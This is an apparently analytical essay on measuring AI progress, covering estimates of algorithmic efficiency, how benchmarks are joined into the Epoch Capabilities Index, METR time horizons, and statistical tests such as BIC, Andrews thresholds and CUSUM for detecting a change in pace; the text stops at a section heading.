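Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an early estimate for image recognition in 2020. They re-ran published models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a later image recognition study that found faster progress. In that study, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 9 months (95% interval: 4 to 25 months).

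In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the approach to text. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known formula in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters and more data. They then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, in amounts that grow exponentially with time:

effective parameters = parameters × exp(rate × years since the reference date)

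and likewise for data. After fitting about 90 versions of this model, they concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every 8 months, or 2.8× a year. The 90% interval is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to anything from about 1.5× to 64× a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the work, gives a narrower 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which the researchers later widened after updating the data.

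The same paper used data on more than 200 models, spanning a decade, to test whether algorithmic progress had sped up. The researchers let the rate differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff every time, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and warned that the test had too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one.

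Another weakness of the estimate is that it assumes every developer has equally good methods at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, calls Whitfill's argument a potentially devastating rebuttal.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) dealt with this problem by giving each major developer its own term in the regression. They used 809 models and one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Between their first period, which ended in September 2023, and their last, which began in July 2024, progress shared by the whole field was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly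 rate is roughly 3.5×.

Their study also shows that a single model is weak evidence of an algorithmic gain. After allowing for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. If these differences follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is a factor of about four. A model with a tenfold gain would be only 1.6 standard deviations above the trend, and about one ordinary model in 18 would be at least that far above it. A broad index should have less scatter than a single benchmark, but a ninefold gain like o1's would still be easier to confirm from several models than from one.

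These estimates mostly reflect pretraining, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use afterwards. In its February 2026 review of the evidence, Epoch AI included later training and gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

### Gains that grow with scale

If efficiency improved by a steady 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, yet their designs are recognisably similar. Better data may explain much of the efficiency gap, and so may old inventions that help more as developers scale up, as in the first section's comparison of the Transformer with the older LSTM.

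*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests the inventions credited with the gains by running ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Each ablation replaced a modern component with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes were worth less than 2×, and some almost nothing. The gains also overlapped. Four improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 would have been worth 3.55× if their separate effects multiplied, but together they were worth only 1.33×.

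*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a somewhat larger effect from a similar experiment. In a model with 165 million parameters, three improvements that help at any scale were together equivalent to using about 3.5× as much compute. Both results are far smaller than the thousands-fold gains that the historical studies implied.

The team then trained each design at many sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

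loss − 1.9 = A × (training compute)^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the losses of the modern Transformer and the LSTM equal gives the compute-equivalent gain as a function of the LSTM's compute, C:

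gain is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage, though nobody has invented anything new.

A second change also matters little in small training runs but more in large ones. Around 2020, developers followed a rule of spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers showed that model size and data should grow together, a rule named after their Chinchilla model. This correction was worth 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the team takes as a typical budget for notable models in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was worth 352× at that budget, and everything else the team counted was worth 2.6×. These gains multiply to about 3,360×, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of that total in logarithmic terms.

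The yearly rate therefore depends on the baseline. As modern Transformers are trained with more compute, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over a slightly simpler Transformer stays at about 2×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, makes the same point with a hypothetical example. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and made no further algorithmic changes, and the advantage over LSTMs had grown tenfold by 2025 through scaling alone, the usual method would report about 40% algorithmic progress a year.

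### What this does to the baseline

In the straight-line model, such a method changes k as well as b. Suppose that in the invented example a new method raises k from 5 to 6 but leaves the score at 10²⁴ FLOP unchanged. Researchers who test it at that scale will see no benefit. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the old method would need 1.6 times the compute to match it, and at 10²⁶, 2.5 times. An observer who still assumed k was 5 would see b rise for years as compute grew, and might think each new model used a new idea.

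A baseline that adds a fixed amount to b every year is therefore reliable only while compute grows at its usual rate. If developers expand compute faster, old methods will add more to b each year, and the observer will see b accelerate without a new idea. If developers stop expanding compute, old methods will add less, and a new idea could go unnoticed because it only keeps b rising at its usual rate.

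Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that from 2017 to 2025 efficiency doubled about every 7 months (about 3.3× a year) along the path of growing compute, but only about every 13 months (about 1.9× a year) at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. These estimates use higher figures from an earlier version of the ablation study. Most of the gain at constant compute still comes from the Transformer.

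Forethought also thinks the ablation study may have understated the effect. The study treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant 2× gain. One other paper estimated a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another estimated 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain increased with compute. The estimates differ in size, but if the gain does increase with compute, another improvement that seemed fixed depends on scale. Forethought suspects that the gain from reinforcement learning also depends on scale, because a model must succeed at some tasks before a developer can reward its successes, but no experiment has settled this.

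The ablation study also has serious limits. Its largest models had only 29 million parameters. Its LSTM runs stayed below about 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and the team extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two values of α were a quarter larger or smaller, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP kept at its measured value, the total gain could be as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×, instead of 3,360×. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning. The difference in slope is well measured within the tested range, but the total gain at frontier scale is only a rough guess.

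The study also stops in 2023 and does not test better data or later stages of training. Ho points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods cannot easily explain that, because their gains grow only when compute does. The study's challenge is therefore strongest for estimates based on pretraining before 2023 and weaker for the recent period, where an observer would now look for a break.

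A small practical test suggests slower progress than the highest estimates. nanochat, a recent open project, can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. The forum post attributes about 6× of this to cheaper hardware, which leaves 100×, or 1.9× a year, for better data, better methods and more efficient use of the chips. The split is a guess, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this test would barely reflect methods that help only at large scale.

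### Frontier progress and catch-up

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Frontier progress is the improvement in what the best developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. Catch-up is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Catch-up can be much faster because later developers know the goal is achievable, may know how the first developer did it, and can train on the first model's outputs.

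Distillation most clearly shows the difference between catch-up gains and frontier gains. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, a 2018 language model, while using about 3% of the compute. This was a catch-up gain of more than thirtyfold, but it did not advance the frontier because DistilBERT was slightly worse than BERT and could not have existed without it.

Mertens and colleagues found a similar contrast across the industry. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. But the compute needed for a fixed, low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Their data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new, so the frontier figure may not apply to later models.

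The highest well-known estimate of catch-up comes from Aaron Scher (2025). For each successive level of a capability index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median across levels was a 16× reduction in compute per year, and a weighted average was almost 60×. Epoch AI notes that Scher's overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

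Several problems suggest that 60× is too high. Each line is based on only a few models, and one level gave a rate of about 30,000× a year. The method selects the models with the lowest compute figures, so it favours models whose compute has been underestimated. If the first model to reach a level was unusually inefficient, as critics say Grok 3 was, an ordinary successor looks like a large advance. Later models are also more likely to have been tuned for the benchmarks, and reasoning models replace some training compute with inference compute. However, Scher found that removing Grok 3 and another suspected outlier lowered the average only to 44× and left the median at 16×, so inefficient early models alone do not explain the fast rate.

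Prices suggest slower catch-up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examined the cost of running open models at a fixed level of performance. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it found that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3× a year. This figure applies to running models, not training them, and the forum post attributes most of the improvement to small models distilled from large models that keep getting better.

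Catch-up rates help estimate how soon smaller developers could reach a dangerous capability, but they are a poor baseline for detecting new ideas at the frontier. With a k of 0.168, a catch-up rate of 20× a year corresponds to a rise in b of 0.168 × ln(20), or 0.5 units a year. An observer who expected that rise would see nothing unusual if frontier progress accelerated from 0.3 to 0.5 units a year.

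## Can scores from different benchmarks be joined into one measure?

Researchers can join benchmarks with a method borrowed from educational testing, and the resulting scale ranks models well. The distances between models are less reliable, because they depend on which benchmarks the researchers include and on the shape of curve they assume. This makes it harder to detect a change in the pace of progress, which is calculated by dividing those distances by time.

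### Why one benchmark is not enough

Because scores bunch near the two ends of the scale, a benchmark can only separate models whose ability is close to its difficulty. According to Epoch AI, models improve so fast that they don't stay in that range for long, and benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as the best models reach the top of the scale. If a benchmark lasts two years and a new frontier model appears every three months, the series has only eight points, and those near either end of the scale are of little use for comparing models.

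*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, uses a simplified model to show that a benchmark measures capability less precisely as scores approach the maximum. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, would put a model at 161.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), give or take 0.75 points. A score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. The ECI frontier has recently advanced by about 14 points a year, so the uncertainty grows from less than three weeks of progress to more than three months.

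The reason is that the curve relating ability to score is S-shaped. Its steepness at a score p is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. The curve is about a fifth as steep at 95%, so the same error in the score produces an error in ability about five times as large. According to the post, its assumption of equal noise at every score is poor near 0% and 100%.

### The stitching equation

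Ho, Denain and colleagues built the 2025 index by fitting one equation to every score they had:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the standard S-shaped curve. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The equation comes from item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams.

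A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of ability it covers. WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21, so a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Two benchmarks can be put on the same scale if some models have taken both. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and models P and Q score 73% and 88% on it. Their capabilities are then 1 and 2, because σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(2) is 0.88. On a harder benchmark, P scores 12% and Q scores 50%. A score of 50% means that the difficulty equals Q's capability, which is 2. P's capability is one unit below that difficulty, and its score of 12% is σ(−2), so the slope is 2.

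Now model R takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88%. Its capability must be 3, because σ(2 × (3 − 2)) is 0.88. The equation predicts that R would score about 95% on the easy benchmark, so we can compare R with any model that took only the easy one.

Real scores are noisy, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them with the smallest total squared error. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with three or fewer scores. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others came from outside sources, which often don't.

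The fit uses no release dates, so the steady rise of the frontier over time is a result rather than an assumption. The equation also predicts individual scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It does worst on the newest and hardest benchmarks, where most models still score near zero. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates how difficult those are.

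### From the paper's units to ECI points

The equation alone doesn't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

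In the paper's units, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The gap of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one unit is worth about 24 points:

ECI ≈ 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81)

The formula is approximate. Using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 1.97, would give 29 points per unit. The GPT-5 anchor is also mismatched, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* uses medium reasoning effort, while the paper's 2.65 is for high effort. Still, the formula comes close to Epoch AI's scores for models in between. It gives 141.2 for o1 and 146.7 for o3, while Epoch AI lists 142.7 and 147.1.

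The frontier's yearly gain of 0.55 units in the previous section equals about 13 ECI points. Ten times the training compute adds about 9 points, and the ordinary yearly rise in b adds about 7.

Converting units this way cannot create or hide a change of pace. It multiplies the pace before and after a supposed break by the same factor, 23.8, so the ratio between them stays the same.

### The 2026 revision

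The researchers behind the 2025 paper used a crude method for error bars. They moved one model's capability up or down until the fit was 5% worse, and took that distance as the uncertainty. The 5% cutoff is arbitrary, so the bars don't correspond to any stated probability, and readers can't use them to judge how likely it is that one model is better than another.

Epoch AI has since rebuilt the index as a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists better-justified uncertainty and direct comparison of models as the benefits. The new method produces thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, each reasonably consistent with the scores. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Each set includes every model, so readers can compare models A and B by counting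 how often A's capability is higher, even if their intervals overlap.

The new version also gives each benchmark its own noise level and assumes that noise shrinks near the ends of the scale:

standard deviation = 2 × s × √(p × (1 − p))

where s is the benchmark's noise at 50% and p is the expected score. If s is 10 percentage points, the noise at 95% is only 4.4 points. Under this assumption, a score of 95% gives an estimate of ability about 2.3 times less precise than a score of 50%, instead of five times. High scores therefore count for more than they would with constant noise.

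The probability distribution in the new model cannot produce exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects to the effect of that choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A rough calculation shows why the choice could matter. With s at 10 points, replacing a perfect score with 99.99% instead of 99.9% makes an expected score of 98% about five times more plausible relative to one of 95%, even though the AI model's answers are the same.

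The S-shaped curve and the two anchor models are unchanged, so any change in the ranking or the trend would have to come from the new treatment of noise and the new starting assumptions, not from a new definition of capability. The anchors have no uncertainty, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If the true gap between the anchors were 10% larger, every pace measured in ECI points would be off by the same proportion, but a comparison of two paces would be unaffected.

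In Epoch AI's frontier data, o3's published interval is 145.3 to 148.5 and o1-mini's is 133.0 to 138.0. At 14 points a year, those widths equal about three and four months of progress. Epoch AI also refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's central estimate may shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Anyone testing for a break should therefore download the full series each time instead of adding new scores to an old copy.

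### Time horizons

The other long series is METR's measurements of models' time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% success. The paper uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six of them, such as picking out which file is likely to hold a password, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven research engineering tasks take about eight hours each. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

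The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(α × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's time horizon. The equation has the same form as the stitching equation, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But each model now has its own slope, and the researchers measure difficulty by timing people instead of inferring it from the scores.

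A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. Horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter, so the same model would complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, about 20% of five-hour tasks.

Across 13 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the last in that series, reached about 50 minutes. These lengths depend on whose work is timed. When METR had people fix problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that factor were the same for every task, timing slower workers would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged.

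A more serious problem arises once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, because only a handful of results then determine where its curve crosses 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. That is longer than the seven research tasks and close to the end of the suite's range, where the confidence intervals become very wide. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task lengths at eight hours lowers the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

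Results on very short tasks can also distort the estimate for long ones. According to the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes would lower its time horizon by about 25%. This happens because a single curve is fitted to tasks of all lengths. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

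Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but researchers would have to time people doing them. One attempt at each of a hundred 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, well over the total for the original study.

### Models have different strengths

ECI gives each model one number, which works only to the extent that models good at one kind of task are good at others. Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

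Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for patterns in benchmark scores with principal component analysis, a method that finds the few dimensions that account for most of the variation in a set of scores. He found two. The first was close to general capability. The second, which he called "Claudiness", combined strong coding ability with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

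Newer models show the same pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 in an index based only on mathematics benchmarks and 164 in one based on software engineering, where it is three points below Fable 5.1. Which model is ahead therefore depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

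There is no natural way to choose that mix. Suppose model A leads model B by 6 points on a mathematics benchmark and trails it by 3 on a coding benchmark. If both count equally, A is 1.5 points ahead on average. Now suppose the coding benchmark's owners split it into two similar halves and publish a score for each. With the same questions and answers, A leads by 6 once and trails by 3 twice, so the two models are level on average.

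Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method treats a benchmark's average score as a single result, whether the average covers a few dozen questions or the roughly 16,000 in MMLU. Splitting a benchmark in two therefore has almost the same effect as doubling its weight. Fitting the equation to individual questions would solve this, but results for many benchmarks aren't published question by question.

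Changing the mix of benchmarks in an index distorts its trend more than keeping an imperfect mix. If test designers add several hard coding benchmarks in one year, models that are strong at coding will rise faster on the index. The graph would show faster general progress even if developers had kept improving their models at the usual rate.

### Stretching the scale can bend the trend

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that benchmark data can show that one model is better than another, but that the size of the gap comes from assumptions. If this is right, claims of acceleration are weakly supported, because they compare the sizes of gaps.

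Suppose five frontier models come out a year apart. The second scale below is the same as the first up to 120, but doubles every distance above that.

| Year | Original scale | Yearly gain | Stretched scale | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 120 | 10 |
| 3 | 130 | 10 | 140 | 20 |
| 4 | 140 | 10 | 160 | 20 |

Both scales put the models in the same order, but progress is steady on the original scale, while the rate of progress doubles after year 2 on the stretched one. Someone who began with the stretched scale could remove the acceleration just as easily by compressing the scale.

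Time horizons are a real example. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. Measured in minutes, the gain of 426 is larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the gain is 1.3, which is large but not absurd. Researchers usually plot horizons in doublings, and the long-run trend on that scale is nearly a straight line.

ECI seems to avoid this freedom only because its equation assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its difficulty and slope, and that curve determines the distances. On it, going from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. If the curve were instead a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the first gain would be about 1.5 times the second. The two shapes fit the data almost equally well. In a comparison the essay cites, the S-curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation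 in scores and the cut-off line for 86.8%.

The essay concedes that the choice of curve probably doesn't matter much for the broad picture. The larger concern it raises is that benchmarks change along with the models. Designers want tests that separate current frontier models, so new benchmarks tend to reflect what those models have recently become good at. According to the essay, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones.

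The kind of task may explain some of that. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, it completes the task 54% of the time. On a one-step test, the same improvement adds only two percentage points.

The equation is meant to account for steeper benchmarks through α. But if a benchmark's true slope is 2 and the fitted slope is 1.5, a real gain of 1 unit appears as 1.33, and progress seems a third faster than it was. This could happen if the fit pulls unusual slopes towards the average, as the 2025 version did slightly. This explanation is only a possibility, though, and the evidence for it is far from conclusive by the essay's own account. Newer benchmarks may really be steeper, and the equation may be correcting for that as intended.

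*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tests more directly how fragile the distances between models are. It builds a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores and uses it to measure how fast the price of AI falls when quality is held constant. Removing benchmarks with signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998. But the distances between models shifted enough to change the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.49 log points, compared with a main estimate of 0.73.

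Economists and people testing for a break therefore can't justify using such a scale by pointing to a stable leaderboard.

### Which conclusions survive

Some comparisons don't depend on the spacing between scores. If an open-weight model reaches the level that the best closed model had nine months earlier, the lag is nine months on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Likewise, if developers actually trained a model with the old method and needed nine times the compute to match a model trained with the new method, the factor would be nine on any such scale. The estimates in the previous section depend more on the spacing, because they usually extrapolate a straight line to compute levels at which nobody used the old method.

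Comparisons over the same part of the scale are also fairly safe. Suppose models built with a new technique go from 120 to 140 in one year, while models without it take two years. Stretching that range affects both groups equally, so the first group still improves twice as fast overall. This doesn't hold for a frontier trend, because the models before and after a break occupy different parts of the scale.

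Agreement between measures can help with frontier trends. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their capability scores to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models the two datasets shared and keeping the rest to check it. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. By their formula, a doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 units on their capability scale, or about 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points Epoch AI quoted when it launched the index.

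This is encouraging because the two measures are built differently. One combines average scores on dozens of public benchmarks, and the other relies on timed human work. If uneven spacing caused a bend in both, each scale would have to be uneven at the level the frontier had reached on the same date, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the measures were independent.

The two series aren't fully independent, however. Both appear to speed up in 2024, possibly for a shared reason unrelated to the pace of AI progress. Around then, designers introduced many benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as reasoning models arrived. In METR's suite, frontier models were moving from the one-step tasks to the longer ones. Each series may therefore have switched, at about the same time, to a kind of test on which measured progress is faster.

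Some other measures overlap more directly. Epoch AI's indexes for mathematics and software engineering use subsets of the benchmarks in the general index, so part of their agreement with it is automatic. Its cybersecurity index is a better check because it includes many benchmarks that the general one doesn't. Pretraining loss uses no benchmarks, but it covers only the first stage of training.

A single benchmark with a very wide range would not need to be joined to others. WeirdML comes close, since its scores rise from 20% to 80% over 35 points of capability, or two and a half years of progress at the recent pace. But it is less precise, because its score rises so slowly with capability that the same error in the score produces an error in capability 2.6 times as large as on ARC-AGI.

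## How does a statistical test find a change in the pace of progress?

A test for a break compares how well two trends fit the same scores, one that stays the same throughout and one that changes at some date. If the changing trend fits much better than chance would explain, the test detects a break. A historian of AI can run this test on a finished series, using scores from both sides of the supposed break, but someone watching for a new idea gets one more score every few months and has to decide each time whether to raise an alarm.

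A test designed to find past breaks produces too many false alarms if it is repeated after every model release. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, 20 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Repeated tests on a growing series share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Statisticians have therefore developed separate methods for finding past breaks and for detecting new ones as data arrive.

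### Fitting two lines to a finished series

The usual way to find a past break is to fit the break equation from the first section to the scores themselves. The simplest form leaves out the jump, which gives two straight lines that meet at the break date T. Keeping the jump allows for a level shift, so the lines no longer have to meet.

If T were known, this would be an ordinary regression. Because T is unknown, the researcher picks a candidate date, fits both slopes, adds up the squared residuals, and repeats this for the other candidate dates. The estimate of T is the date with the smallest total. Harvey and Leybourne (2013), in *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change*, call this the common procedure when the noise is stationary (roughly, when its average and spread stay the same). The procedure is less reliable when each model's residual resembles the previous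 one's, as often happens with AI models.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because the extra pace can be set to zero. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for the added flexibility:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + p × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared residuals and p is the number of fitted quantities. The test selects the curve with the lower BIC. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this criterion to choose between a single line and a line with one break, one of eight curves it compares.

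Suppose a single line fitted to 12 models leaves an RSS of 60, and the best pair of lines leaves 30. The single line has two fitted quantities, so its BIC is 12 × ln(5) + 2 × ln(12), or 24.3. The pair has four (the start, two slopes and the date), so its BIC is 12 × ln(2.5) + 4 × ln(12), or 20.9. The pair has the lower BIC, so the test selects the break. If the pair had left an RSS of 45, its BIC would have been 25.8, and the test would have selected the single line. With 12 models, the second line has to reduce the RSS by about a third to be selected.

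The best-fitting date is uncertain. As a rough guide, in a series of 12 observations, any date whose RSS is less than about 38% above the minimum remains plausible. In the example, this includes every date with an RSS below 41, a range that could easily cover a year.

### Why searching over dates needs a stricter test

A researcher who searches every date for a break and keeps the strongest result is more likely to mistake random variation for a break than one who tests a single date chosen in advance. The ordinary significance threshold doesn't account for this search, so it is too easy to pass.

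The standard correction keeps the search and raises the threshold. According to lecture notes by the economist Anna Mikusheva, statisticians had long known that they could take the largest test statistic over all dates, but nobody knew its distribution until Donald Andrews worked it out in 1993. A correction by Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives more accurate thresholds. These are the ones for a 5% false alarm rate:

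| Where the break may lie | One quantity may change | Two quantities may change |
|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint, chosen in advance | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Anywhere in the middle 70% of the series | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Anywhere in the middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

The researcher compares these thresholds with n × ln(RSS of one line / RSS of two lines), which in the example is 12 × ln(2), or 8.3. If the researcher had named the date beforehand, perhaps because a new kind of model came out that day, 8.3 would be strong evidence of a change in slope. If the researcher searched for the date, 8.3 falls just short of the 5% threshold. By the same theory, a researcher who searched but used the ordinary threshold would find a break in roughly a third of series that had none.

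BIC doesn't fully correct for the search either, because it counts the break date as one ordinary parameter. It selects two joined lines whenever the test number exceeds 2 × ln(n), which is only 5.0 for 12 models. This threshold rises with the number of models but doesn't reach Andrews's 8.68 until there are about 77. For the dozen or two models in a typical frontier series, I would treat a BIC result in favor of two lines only as a reason to look further.

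Andrews's thresholds are approximate here because they assume a long series and explanatory variables that don't trend, whereas calendar time always increases. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the distribution of a related test also changes when the variables trend. A researcher can instead find the threshold by simulation, generating thousands of artificial series with one straight trend, the real release dates and realistic noise. The researcher then runs the whole search on each series and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

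The trimming at the ends matters more to anyone who wants to detect a change early. If a series covers three years and the search leaves out the last 15%, it cannot find a break in the most recent five months. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* develops tests that work wherever the break lies, but no test can reliably detect a break with only one or two scores after it.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. In one version, the researcher tests for a single break, splits the series there, and then tests each piece for another. The threshold for accepting a break rises at each step because there are more places to search. Each piece must also contain a minimum share of the data. With 15 frontier models, a minimum of 15% is barely more than two models, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. A series this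 short can support one break, or perhaps two if they are large.

### Adding up small surprises

A standard method for raising alarms is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection. It needs a baseline fitted to earlier models and a standardised residual for each new one. The rule is

new sum = max(0, old sum + standardised residual − allowance)

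and the observer raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. The allowance stops ordinary luck from piling up. Observers usually set it to half the shift they want to catch, so an allowance of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

Suppose that six new models have these residuals, and that the threshold is 3:

| Model | Standardised residual | Residual minus allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
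| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

The test raises an alarm at the sixth model, although none of the six would look unusual alone. The sum was last at zero just before the third model, which gives a rough date for the break.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but longer delays. *XCHART Statement* (SAS Institute, 1999), a manual page for statistical software, tabulates the trade-off for an allowance of 0.5. With a threshold of 3, a false alarm comes on average once in 118 observations, and a true shift of one standard deviation takes 6.4 observations to detect. With a threshold of 5, false alarms come once in 931 observations, but the delay rises to 10.4. Small shifts take much longer to detect. At a threshold of 3, a shift of half a standard deviation takes 17 observations,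 while a shift of two standard deviations takes fewer than three.

These figures assume that the baseline is exactly right, but a baseline fitted to 20 models won't be. If it is a quarter of a standard deviation too low, every new model's lead over it is overstated by that amount, and the table implies a false alarm once in 39 observations instead of once in 118.

### Keeping a probability for every possible break

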